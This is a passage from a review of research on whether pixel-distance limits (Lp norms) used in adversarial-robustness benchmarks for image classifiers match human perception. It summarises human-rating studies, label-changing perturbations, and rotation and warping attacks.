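A distance can rank images roughly as people do even if it fails as an exact threshold. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. They ran six attacks at five strengths on each of 12 ImageNet photographs, producing 360 adversarial examples. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people saw each example beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

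They then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the average ratings, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order. L∞ did worst of all 18 measures, at 0.645. L0 reached 0.915 and L2 reached 0.958. SSIM, which its inventors designed to match perception, scored 0.939. Only one measure, Most Apparent Distortion, beat L2, with 0.973.

Fezza and colleagues concluded that Lp norms are unsuitable and that the perceptual measures are a solid alternative. Their figures support this for L∞ but not for L2. They relied partly on a second score, the linear correlation after fitting a curve, which was 0.914 for L2 and 0.936 for SSIM. But the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is a logarithm of the mean squared error, scored 0.962. It contains the same information as L2, so L2's lower score reflects the scale of its numbers and how well the curve fitted them.

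This was an easy test for L2. The strongest setting of the fast gradient sign method was 200 times the weakest, and any measure that grows with attack strength will rank attacks across such a wide range fairly well. All six attacks also follow a network's gradients, and the set did not include a comparison of the same change in two places, as Sen and colleagues' did.

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, found a similarly modest gap between L1 distance and people's judgments. Twenty people each looked at ten source images and, for each one, picked the five closest from up to 20 altered copies. On average, a participant's five differed from the group's by 0.73 images. The five closest by L1 distance differed from the group's by 1.18, so most of them still matched.

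### Noise, patches and filters

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, tested a much wider range of changes. They implemented 20 attacks on six data sets and collected 1,526 responses of about 20 judgements each, mostly from computer science students at three institutions. Ten of the attacks make adversarial examples. The other ten are *backdoor* attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a model so that it responds to a chosen signal, such as a small black and white square in the corner or a colour filter over the whole picture.

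One group of participants saw each altered image beside its original and said whether the two looked identical. A second group judged single images after seeing three unaltered images from the same data set, and a third judged single images with no reference. The table gives the rank correlation between each distance and the share of people who detected the change. The last column covers only attacks that spread noise over the image. SSIM rises with similarity, so its sign is reversed. LPIPS measures distance using a neural network's features.

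| Measure | Original alongside | Three reference images | No reference | Noise only, three reference images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | −0.16 | −0.35 | −0.30 | 0.74 |
| L1 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| L∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Across all attacks, L0 correlates negatively with detection because small patches change few pixels but are very easy to see. The patches altered 6% of the pixels on average, and people who saw the original alongside the patched image detected 92.7% of them. Among attacks that add noise, detection was higher when more pixels changed.

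L∞ shows the opposite pattern. It separates faint noise from bold patches, but it predicted almost none of the differences in visibility among the noise attacks. This is partly because Liu and colleagues set the same limit, 8/255, for most attacks that need one, so the L∞ distances of those attacks hardly differed, although their visibility did. DeepFool, which has no such limit, had an average L∞ distance more than twice that of the fast gradient sign method and an L2 distance less than half as large. Fezza's group found that people often could not see DeepFool's changes, which may help explain why L∞ predicted that group's ratings so badly too.

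Small L2 changes were not always invisible either. Carlini and Wagner saw no difference between their L2 examples and the originals on CIFAR-10, but participants in Liu and colleagues' study detected 23.3% of the images made with that attack when shown the originals alongside. The participants also reported a difference in 5.2% of identical pairs, a rate about 18 percentage points lower. Liu and colleagues enlarged the smaller images to four times their size, which may have made the changes easier to spot.

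### Judging without the original

Every measure in the table predicts detection less well when people cannot see the original. The figure for L2 falls from 0.80 to 0.45, and the figure for LPIPS from 0.78 to 0.59. The clearest example is an Instagram filter that tints the whole picture. It had the largest L2 distance of all the attacks, and 98.6% of people noticed it when they saw the picture beside the original. Without the original, only 33% to 39% found the picture suspicious, presumably because many ordinary photographs have such a tint.

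Average detection across all attacks was 75.9% when people saw the original, 62.2% when they saw three reference images and 67.9% when they saw none. Liu and colleagues took the rise from 62.2% to 67.9% as evidence against the view that people who don't know the data set easily miss adversarial examples. But false alarms on untouched images also rose, from 12.5% with reference images to 23.7% without. The gap between detections and false alarms shrank from about 50 percentage points to 44, so people without references were more likely to call an image altered but slightly worse at telling altered images from untouched ones.

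Noise was also harder to see in ImageNet photographs, which have a lot of detail, than in artificial digits on plain backgrounds, as expected from masking.

### How visible is 8/255?

Benchmarks use a few standard L∞ radii, and how noticeable people find changes of these sizes varies widely. In Sen and colleagues' data, the median participant noticed the fast gradient sign pattern on the panda when the average change reached about 4/255, the radius RobustBench uses for ImageNet. The whole-image pattern also changed every value equally, but people needed 9.5/255 to notice it.

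Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge whether photographs of birds had been altered. Participants mostly missed changes of 1/255, but they caught most changes of 4/255 and more than 80% of those of 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka concluded that perturbations of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks. Participants did not see the original beside each image, but they each saw five versions of each of ten photographs, including the unaltered one, so they could compare from memory.

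A different attack at the same radius was much harder to spot. People flagged 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255 in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that process both images and text. The photographs, participants and instructions also differed from those in the bird study, so the attack alone may not explain the gap.

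The same researchers compared four attacks, all with an L∞ limit of 16/255. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick half of the images, these figures rank the attacks but do not measure how often people would notice them in practice. They still show that images from some attacks looked more altered to these participants than images from others with the same L∞ limit.

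Some researchers have become more careful about what they claim. *RAID* (2025), a data set for testing detectors of AI-generated images, contains perturbations with L∞ radii of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. The paper does not call any of these perturbations imperceptible. It reports SSIM and LPIPS scores for each radius, because an L∞ bound alone does not show how much a perturbation distorts an image.

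## Small perturbations that change what people see

People can notice that an image has changed and still give it the same label, so the studies of visibility do not settle whether an Lp limit keeps the label the same, which is its main purpose. A benchmark based on such a limit is fair only if the human label, the class people assign to the perturbed image, stays the same throughout the norm ball. A single perturbation inside the ball that makes people see a dog instead of a cat refutes this assumption for that image and radius. The effect on the benchmark depends on how common such perturbations are and how often attacks find them.

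### Equal distances, different labels

Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L∞. Each participant saw only one of three sets of images: unaltered images, adversarial examples meant to mislead a neural network but not people, or images meant to mislead both. The two altered sets were at about the same Lp distance from the originals. If a small distance guaranteed that an image kept its label, people would classify the images in both altered sets equally well.

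For L0, the researchers used 75 handwritten digits from MNIST. They made the examples aimed only at the network with the JSMA attack, which was allowed to change up to 15% of the pixels and changed 4.9% on average. A member of the team then edited the same digits by hand while watching the network's output, trying to change as few pixels as possible. These edits changed 4.5% of the pixels, or about 35 out of 784.

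The L2 and L∞ studies each used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and attacks on Mądry's adversarially trained network. The attacks were steered by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, to produce some images that still resembled the originals (high SSIM) and others at the same Lp distance that did not (low SSIM). The table shows how often participants named the original class.

| Study | Distance | Participants | Unaltered | Aimed at the network only | Aimed at people too |
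|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | about 5% of pixels | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The three studies had 399 participants in total, which matches the total in the body of Sharif and colleagues' paper, but the published abstract gives 299.

Participants' confidence ratings suggest that the changes affected the digits and the photographs differently. Confidence averaged 4.19 on the hand-edited digits, against 4.47 on the unaltered ones, so people were almost as sure of their new answers as of their old ones. On the photographs meant to mislead people, confidence fell from 4.31 to 2.97 under L2 and from 4.45 to 3.04 under L∞. Many of these pictures had probably become hard to recognise without clearly showing anything else. The original label no longer fits such a picture well, but if a model changes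 its answer, the new label is no better.

The radii used for the photographs are very large. An L2 distance of 6 is 12 times the radius that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, and spread evenly it changes every value by about 28/255. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the benchmark's 8/255. Sharif and colleagues took 0.1 from Goodfellow's early work. For L2 they found no accepted limit in the literature and settled on 6 by trial. They conceded that people might not be fooled at lower limits, but argued that lower limits might also stop attacks from finding any adversarial examples. This argument is weak for CIFAR-10, since Mądry's group had already reduced the same network's accuracy to 45.8% at 8/255. The two photograph studies refute the general claim that images close in L2 or L∞ share a label, but they do not show that labels change at the benchmark radii.

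The L0 result is harder to dismiss, because the hand edits changed slightly fewer pixels on average than JSMA did. A limit that allows a typical JSMA example would also allow a typical hand-edited digit that people misread. A tighter limit could exclude many of the hand edits and still allow stronger attacks, since Carlini and Wagner needed to change only 16 pixels on average to make their own MNIST network predict a randomly chosen target class.

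### When keeping the same answer is the error

If the human label can change inside the norm ball, a model can also go wrong by keeping its answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied *invariance-based adversarial examples*, small perturbations that change the human label but not the model's answer, in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. The extreme case is a classifier that answers "cat" for every image. It is robust under every norm and at every radius because no perturbation can change its answer, even one that changes the human label.

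A less extreme case is an MNIST classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. It resists most L∞ attacks because small changes rarely push a pixel across the threshold. But adding strokes with a grey value of 0.4 can make a person read a 1 as a 4, and the rounding erases those strokes before classification.

Jacobsen and colleagues also constructed a problem in which one flaw causes both kinds of error. Points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. It measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. Take a point on the inner sphere whose ignored coordinates are all zero. Moving it along one of them by

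√(1.3² − 1²) = 0.83

puts it on the outer sphere, but the classifier still answers "inner". An attacker can also slide a point along the outer sphere until much of its length lies in the ignored coordinates. The classifier then measures too short a distance and answers "inner", although the point never left the outer sphere. A test that looks only for changed answers would catch the sliding point and miss the one that switched spheres.

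### Why no single radius works

The same five researchers then gave a general argument. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call a distance *aligned* with human labels if, for every image x,

dist(x, x1) < dist(x, x2)

whenever x1 has the same label as x and x2 has a different one. In other words, every image of the same class must be closer to x than any image of another class. Lp distances on photographs clearly fail this condition, and Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that meets it is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

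Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people assign x to another class. If the distance is misaligned at x, some image with the same label as x lies further from x than ε*(x). A model can be robust within a radius smaller than ε*(x) and still misclassify that image, because the image is outside the ball of that radius around x. If the radius is larger than ε*(x), the ball contains an image with a different label, and a model that classifies x correctly and gives the same answer throughout the ball will misclassify it.

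Tramèr and colleagues show a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. Suppose the same 3 drawn with thicker strokes differs from the original in 60 pixels. An L0 radius of 15 gives no protection for the thick 3. A radius of 60 covers it, but also requires the model to classify the 5 as a 3.

The argument applies to each image separately, so setting a different radius for each image, a remedy Sharif and colleagues had considered, would only partly help. Individual radii could keep images of other classes out of the ball, but images of the same class would still lie outside it. The argument does not show that small radii are harmful. A model could be robust to changes of 15 pixels and also read the thick 3 correctly, having learned to do so in some other way. But the argument does show that robustness within a ball is not all that people want from a classifier.

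### Testing the trade-off on digits

To find out whether real models make such errors, Tramèr and colleagues needed perturbations that change the human label. Gradients cannot supply these, because nobody has a formula for human judgement. Their program instead started from training images of other classes, in four steps for L0:

1. Take every training image whose label differs from that of the chosen digit, and apply small rotations and shifts that leave its label unchanged.
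2. Select the transformed image closest to the chosen digit.
3. Compute the difference between the two images and divide it into clusters of pixels, which often correspond to strokes.
4. Add different subsets of these clusters to the chosen digit, looking for the smallest change that turns it into the other class.

For example, the program can turn an 8 into a 3 by removing only the strokes that close the two loops and ignoring other differences between the images. The successful L0 examples changed 25.9 pixels on average. A simpler version for L∞ used the full radius of 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an editor that enforced the limit.

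Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people who judged an image chose the same new digit.

| Images | Human label changed |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| L0, made by the program | 55% |
| L∞ = 0.3, made by the program | 21% |
| L∞ = 0.3, made by hand | 26% |
| L∞ = 0.4, made by the program | 37% |
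| L∞ = 0.4, made by hand | 88% |

Contrast can explain the jump for handmade images between 0.3 and 0.4. At a radius of 0.4, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.4 and lower a white one to 0.6, leaving a fifth of the original contrast. At 0.3, two fifths remain, so the original strokes are easier to see. The program did much worse than a person at 0.4, so its success rates understate how many labels an attacker could change.

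Tramèr and colleagues then tested models on the images whose labels had changed. An undefended network matched people's labels on 80% of the L0 images and 33% of the L∞ images at 0.3. A network adversarially trained against L∞ changes of 0.3 matched them on 56% of the L0 images and 0% of the L∞ images. The 0% result matters more because those perturbations lie within the radius used in training, while the L0 changes lie outside it. The percentages come from small sets of images, since only about a fifth to a quarter of those at 0.3 met the 70% standard.

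The clearest case is a model with certified robustness. An earlier group had proved that it was at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that radius, the model gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with people on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%), and on 12% of the handmade ones. A model that always kept the original label would be expected to agree with people at these same rates, since people had relabelled 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the original label is right everywhere in the ball.

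Radii of 0.3 and 0.4 were too large for many MNIST digits, and Tramèr and colleagues call for more careful choices. But they also trained a series of networks at L∞ radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that those trained at larger radii agreed less with people on the relabelled images. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. The training objective at a radius of 0.2 does not reward a network for keeping its label under changes of 0.3, yet the network trained at 0.2 did so more often than an undefended network. A cautious radius therefore keeps training from rewarding wrong answers inside the ball, but it may not prevent wrong answers just outside.

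### How such models pass ordinary tests

Tramèr and colleagues explain how a model can ignore changes that people care about without making mistakes on ordinary test images. MNIST consists of centred, upright digits in nearly pure black and white, and neither its training set nor its test set contains images halfway between a 3 and a 5. A model can therefore misclassify all such images without losing any test accuracy.

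The paper gives a simple example of how this happens. The class is either +1 or −1, and each input has two features. The first always equals half the class, so it is +0.5 or −0.5, and it defines what people mean by the class. The second is +1 or −1 and has little to do with the class in the real world, but it matches the class 99% of the time in the tidied data set. An L∞ attacker with a radius of 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second. A model that uses only the second feature therefore has 99% robust accuracy at that radius, even though it ignores the feature that defines the class.

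Their MNIST counterpart is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This number helps identify 8s, and L∞ changes of 0.4 hardly affect it because most pixels are close to 0 or 1. But making a digit thicker also raises the number, without turning the digit into an 8.

The example also suggests that if developers know a feature should not affect the class, they can vary it at random during training so that the model stops relying on it. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by slightly rotating and shifting digits before attacking them. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained at large L∞ radii still did worse than an undefended model.

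### From digits to photographs

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only data set on which anyone had trained models to resist large perturbations. For photographs, they give individual examples. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet picture, at an L2 distance of 19 from the original, and a hermit crab with a strawberry in another, at a distance of 22. Random noise of the same L2 length is imperceptible in both pictures. A model that gives the same output for all perturbations of length 19 would therefore label the pineapple a goldfinch, and a model sensitive enough to detect the pineapple might also react to the noise. Any data set with small objects has this problem, because a small L2 perturbation can cover a small object.

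An L∞ limit of a few brightness steps prevents an attacker from replacing an object by painting over it, but allows faint patterns across the whole picture. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Random changes of that size are meaningless to a viewer. The 16/255 radius is four times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

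They also warn that some CIFAR-10 defences may already be too robust. Two of these defences aimed at an L∞ radius of 32/255, and other researchers had already gradually changed pictures from one class to another at that radius. All of these examples show that labels can change at a given distance, but not how often an attack in a standard test would change them.

### Human labels at the benchmark radius

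Bartoldson and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 at the usual L∞ radius of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, for an accuracy of 73.71%. Three members of the team classified all 2,629 altered images and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, was a fourth rater. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

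The researchers called an altered image *valid* if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. Of the invalid images, 39% (roughly 280) were deceptive: most raters made the same wrong choice as the model. The others were ambiguous and showed no clear object. Deceptive images are the strongest evidence against the assumption behind the benchmark, because the model was marked wrong for giving the same answer as most raters.

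Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% (7,371 of 10,000) to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273). Invalid images therefore account for more than a quarter of the model's errors. The other 1,902 errors are on images whose original class people could still recognise.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set. They assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the model got right, which nobody checked. The estimate implies that the three raters were right on about 64% of the images they saw, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

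The exact figures deserve some caution because there were only three raters, all from the team that ran the study. They also made some mistakes on the unaltered versions, so the attack did not cause every error, and practice may have helped them on those versions because they saw them last. The validity rule, however, tends to accept images, since one confident and correct answer is enough. The human score of 90.46% does not show how well people would resist an attack designed to fool them, because AutoAttack generated these perturbations to fool the model.

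Removing invalid images also complicates comparisons between models. AutoAttack computes a new perturbation for each model, so an image that becomes invalid when one model is attacked may remain clear when another is. Excluding a fixed list of images based on attacks on one model would favor that model over others, and checking the images separately for each model would require human raters every time.

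*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also shows an attack within the same radius, 8/255, that makes a picture of a house look like a road to people as well as to the model. It argues that researchers should reconsider whether to count such cases as successful attacks. This is a single striking example, so it adds little to the estimate of how often labels change. Researchers still use the radius, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes perturbations within a small Lp limit as often imperceptible.

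### Standard models rarely mislead people

Carlini and Wagner could not tell most of their altered CIFAR-10 images from the originals, while Bartoldson's raters often could not recognise the original class. This is partly because Carlini and Wagner used smaller perturbations. They also attacked networks without adversarial training, whereas Bartoldson's group attacked one of the most robust models available.

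Experiments show that attacks on standard networks have little effect on people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer to each that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. They used perturbations with an L∞ size of 32/255, eight times the ImageNet benchmark radius. In each trial, one of 38 participants saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black and white patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog.

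People made more mistakes on these images than on images with the same perturbation turned upside down. Turning the perturbation upside down does not change its size under any Lp norm, so size cannot explain the difference. In other trials, neither answer was correct. The researchers might show an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the class the perturbation targeted more often than chance, which suggests that the perturbation did more than make the picture harder to see.

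Elsayed and colleagues asked whether their perturbations had fooled participants or changed the true class of the pictures. They defined the true class as the one a person with unlimited time would choose. By that standard, the class had generally stayed the same, and participants had made errors because they saw the pictures so briefly. The standard also makes it impossible to fool someone with unlimited time, because whatever class that person chooses counts as correct. If a perturbation changes that person's choice, it has changed the true class, and a model that switches to the new class is correct.

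Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used L∞ sizes from 2/255 to 16/255. In one experiment, participants saw two copies of the same picture, such as an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. They then chose which copy looked more like a cat. At 2/255, people picked the copy perturbed towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A network that the attack had not targeted did so 85% of the time.

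The effect on people was small but consistent across nearly 400 participants, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. When people had to name what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors even with a perturbation of 16/255. An attack on standard networks can thus influence which of two nearly identical pictures people choose without changing what either appears to show.

### Attacks on robust models

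Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared standard and robust models by attacking four versions of the ResNet-50 network. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training at L2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal.

At an L2 distance of 30, perturbations from the standard network hardly affected people's answers. Perturbations of the same size from the network trained at radius 3 led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. Targeted attacks on this network made people choose the attacker's class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. As a control, the researchers blended each picture with a random picture of the target class, up to the same L2 distance. The blends had no more effect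 than the unaltered pictures. The disruption from the perturbations was about the same at all viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

The L2 distance was the same in all these comparisons, so it cannot account for the differences. They probably arise because the networks rely on different patterns. A standard network adds up many faint patterns that mean nothing to people, so an attacker can change its answer without making the picture look like the new class. Adversarial training discourages reliance on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. To fool a robust network, an attack has to alter larger structures such as outlines and textures, some of which people also use to recognise objects.

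Other evidence fits this account. Veerabadran's group found that perturbations from one kind of standard network followed the edges in a picture more closely than those from another, and participants more often judged that the images with edge-like perturbations resembled the target class. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* reports a similar contrast in models that predict brain activity. Small perturbations made against robust models carried over to other models and changed pictures in meaningful ways, while those made against standard models did neither. People did not label the pictures in that study.

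If the account is right, the benchmark becomes less reliable as models improve on it. Attacks on more robust models can more often succeed only by changing what the picture shows, so a larger share of the remaining "errors" will be invalid. However, greater robustness does not steadily bring models closer to human perception. In the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, perturbations from the network trained at radius 10 disrupted people's answers less than those from the network trained at radius 3.

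The distances in these experiments are also large. An L2 distance of 30 is almost five times the maximum of 6.1 that the ImageNet benchmark allows, although it is small compared with the distance between two ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, which is typically about 130. People needed about twice as much perturbation as a robust network for the same amount of disruption. These results therefore do not establish how many ImageNet labels change at 4/255, and the CIFAR-10 check by Bartoldson's group remains the best evidence at a benchmark radius.

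### Partial agreement with people

Experiments with a fixed list of answers can exaggerate how much people and networks agree. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reexamined this agreement and found it weak and highly variable. Participants seemed to guess from superficial features such as colour, using the few answers on offer as clues. When the researchers controlled for these and other details of the design, agreement fell almost to chance. This is a reason to be cautious about the 60% success rate of Gaziv's targeted attacks, since a participant who sees a greenish blur may choose "frog" without seeing a frog. Such guessing matters less for the 90% disruption rate, because a person who has to guess from colour can no longer recognise the original animal.

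In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust models divide up images the way people do. They took four ImageNet models adversarially trained at an L∞ radius of 4/255 and used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of the models confidently give different answers. Sixty people then chose between the two answers.

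Each model's answers matched people's choices on 49% to 51% of the pictures made so that it and another model gave opposite answers. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The average over the four models had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two models matched the person's choice each time. Only the differences between models are therefore informative, and no model stood out. In a simulation, a model that classified pictures the way people do would have matched their choices on about 86% of the pictures, and the other models would have matched fewer.

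Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues reconcile this gap with earlier results such as Gaziv's by arguing that robust models share some of people's sensitivities but still place many class boundaries differently than people do. Adversarial training constrains a model only within a small distance of natural photographs, and the generated pictures lie beyond that distance. Among the 17 models, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

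## Images that look alike but lie far apart

An Lp limit permits some changes that give an image a new label, but it also rules out many that hardly matter to a viewer. Sharif and colleagues ask whether a small distance is necessary for similarity, which would mean that every image that looks like the original also lies close to it. If some similar images lie far away, an attacker who stays inside the norm ball misses usable adversarial examples, and a defender who trains only inside it leaves the model unprotected against them.

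### Why a one-pixel shift is a large change

An Lp distance compares the pixels at the same position in two images. If an image moves one pixel to the right, position i holds the value that was at i − 1, so the change there is the difference between two neighbouring pixels. That difference is almost zero in a clear sky, but at an edge it is the full contrast between the two sides.

In an 8 × 8 greyscale image of vertical stripes one pixel wide, every row is 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1. After a sideways shift of one pixel, with the pattern continuing past the border, every row is 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0. All 64 pixels have changed by the full range, so the L2 distance is √64 = 8, the largest possible for an image of this size. Wider stripes have fewer edges, so the same shift changes fewer pixels and gives a smaller L2 distance.

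| Stripe width | Pixels changed by the shift | L2 distance to the shifted copy | L∞ distance to the shifted copy | L2 distance to a plain grey square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 32 | 5.7 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

For the narrowest stripes, a plain grey square is half as far from the original as the shifted copy is. Shifting the stripes by one more pixel makes them match the original again, so the distance falls to 0 even though the shift has doubled.

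Photographs have fewer sharp edges, but a single edge can be enough for a small shift to produce a large L2 distance. Suppose a 32 × 32 colour image is black on the left and white on the right. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 32 pixels by 1 in each of three colour channels, for an L2 distance of √96 ≈ 9.8. The usual L∞ radius of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of at most 1.74 for an image of this size.

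Sharif and colleagues measured two real cases at this image size, pictures of a dog and a horse that a network misclassified as a cat and a truck after a rotation and a shift. In both cases, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83, more than 30 times the RobustBench radius of 0.5, and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. A viewer comparing the original and altered pictures can see the tilt, but each pair plainly shows the same animal.

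### Rotations and shifts as attacks

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, attacked classifiers using only rotations and shifts. Their attacker may rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by roughly 10% in each direction, which means 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. Black pixels fill the gaps. Each attack is defined by just an angle and two shifts, so a program can try many combinations. They tried 31 angles and five values for each shift, or 775 versions of every image, and counted the classifier as correct on an image only if it got every version right.

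| Data set | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy after one random movement | Accuracy over the whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, L∞ | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, L∞ | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
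| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | Random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |

Training within an L∞ ball gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, and it made the network more vulnerable on MNIST. Most of the added vulnerability on MNIST was to shifts. When the attacker could only shift the digits, the standard network kept 89.8% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 34.1%. The two did about equally well against rotations alone. Engstrom and colleagues also combined rotations and shifts with L∞ perturbations and found that the drops in accuracy roughly added up, which suggests that the two kinds of attack exploit largely separate weaknesses.

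The black borders might have caused the errors by cutting off part of the picture. To check, the researchers retrained the networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images placed on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost. With standard training, accuracy over the grid was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Gradient search is a poor way to find the worst rotation. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, 200 steps of gradient search over the angle and shifts left accuracy at 62.7%. Picking the worst of ten random movements reduced it to 20.1%, and the grid search reduced it to 2.8%. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and shifts vary, and gradient search usually stops at the nearest one. Mądry's group had found that different PGD searches within an L∞ ball ended at nearly equal losses. A tester who expected the same for rotations and relied on gradient search would greatly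 overestimate a model's robustness.

Defences work better when they target the movements themselves. Training on the worst of ten random movements raised accuracy over the grid to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet. The best results, about 82% and 56%, came from training over a slightly wider range of movements and taking a vote over the network's predictions for several randomly moved copies of each input.

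### Warping and its own measure of size

A rotation moves every pixel by the same rule, but Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let each pixel move separately. Each pixel in the new image has a displacement, a pair of numbers that determines which point in the original supplies its value. If that point falls between pixels, the new pixel's value is a weighted average of the four nearest.

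Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 and its right-hand neighbour 0.8. Taking the value from three tenths of a pixel to the right gives

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38.

The pixel has changed by 0.18 (46/255), nearly six times the usual L∞ radius, although nothing in the picture has moved by even half a pixel.

Xiao and colleagues therefore measured the size of a warp by adding up, over the whole image, the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels. Rippling or tearing the picture makes this sum large. Moving every pixel by the same amount, however far, leaves it at zero, so by this measure shifting the stripes causes no distortion, even though it puts the two images as far apart as possible in L2. The attack minimises the sum of a loss based on Carlini and Wagner's logit objective and 0.05 times the size of the warp.

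The warping attack succeeded on at least 98.8% of images against undefended networks and on 28% to 50% against networks with adversarial training under L∞. Against the same trained networks, the fast gradient sign method and Carlini and Wagner's attack, limited to the L∞ radii used in training, succeeded on less than 10% of images for MNIST and at most 23% for CIFAR-10. The training therefore left the networks vulnerable to warping. The results don't show that warping is the stronger attack at equal size, because it had a penalty but no fixed limit, while the other two attacks had to stay within one.

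The researchers showed 93 people ImageNet-type photographs beside their warped versions, each pair for two seconds, and asked which image was more realistic. People chose the warped one in 47% of 2,740 trials, where 50% would mean no preference. Someone could notice a difference between the two images and still find both realistic, so the result is good evidence that the warped images are inconspicuous but weaker evidence that they are indistinguishable from the originals.

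### Colour and texture

Changing the colours of a picture also produces large distances, because it affects nearly every pixel, as the tinting filter in Liu's study did.

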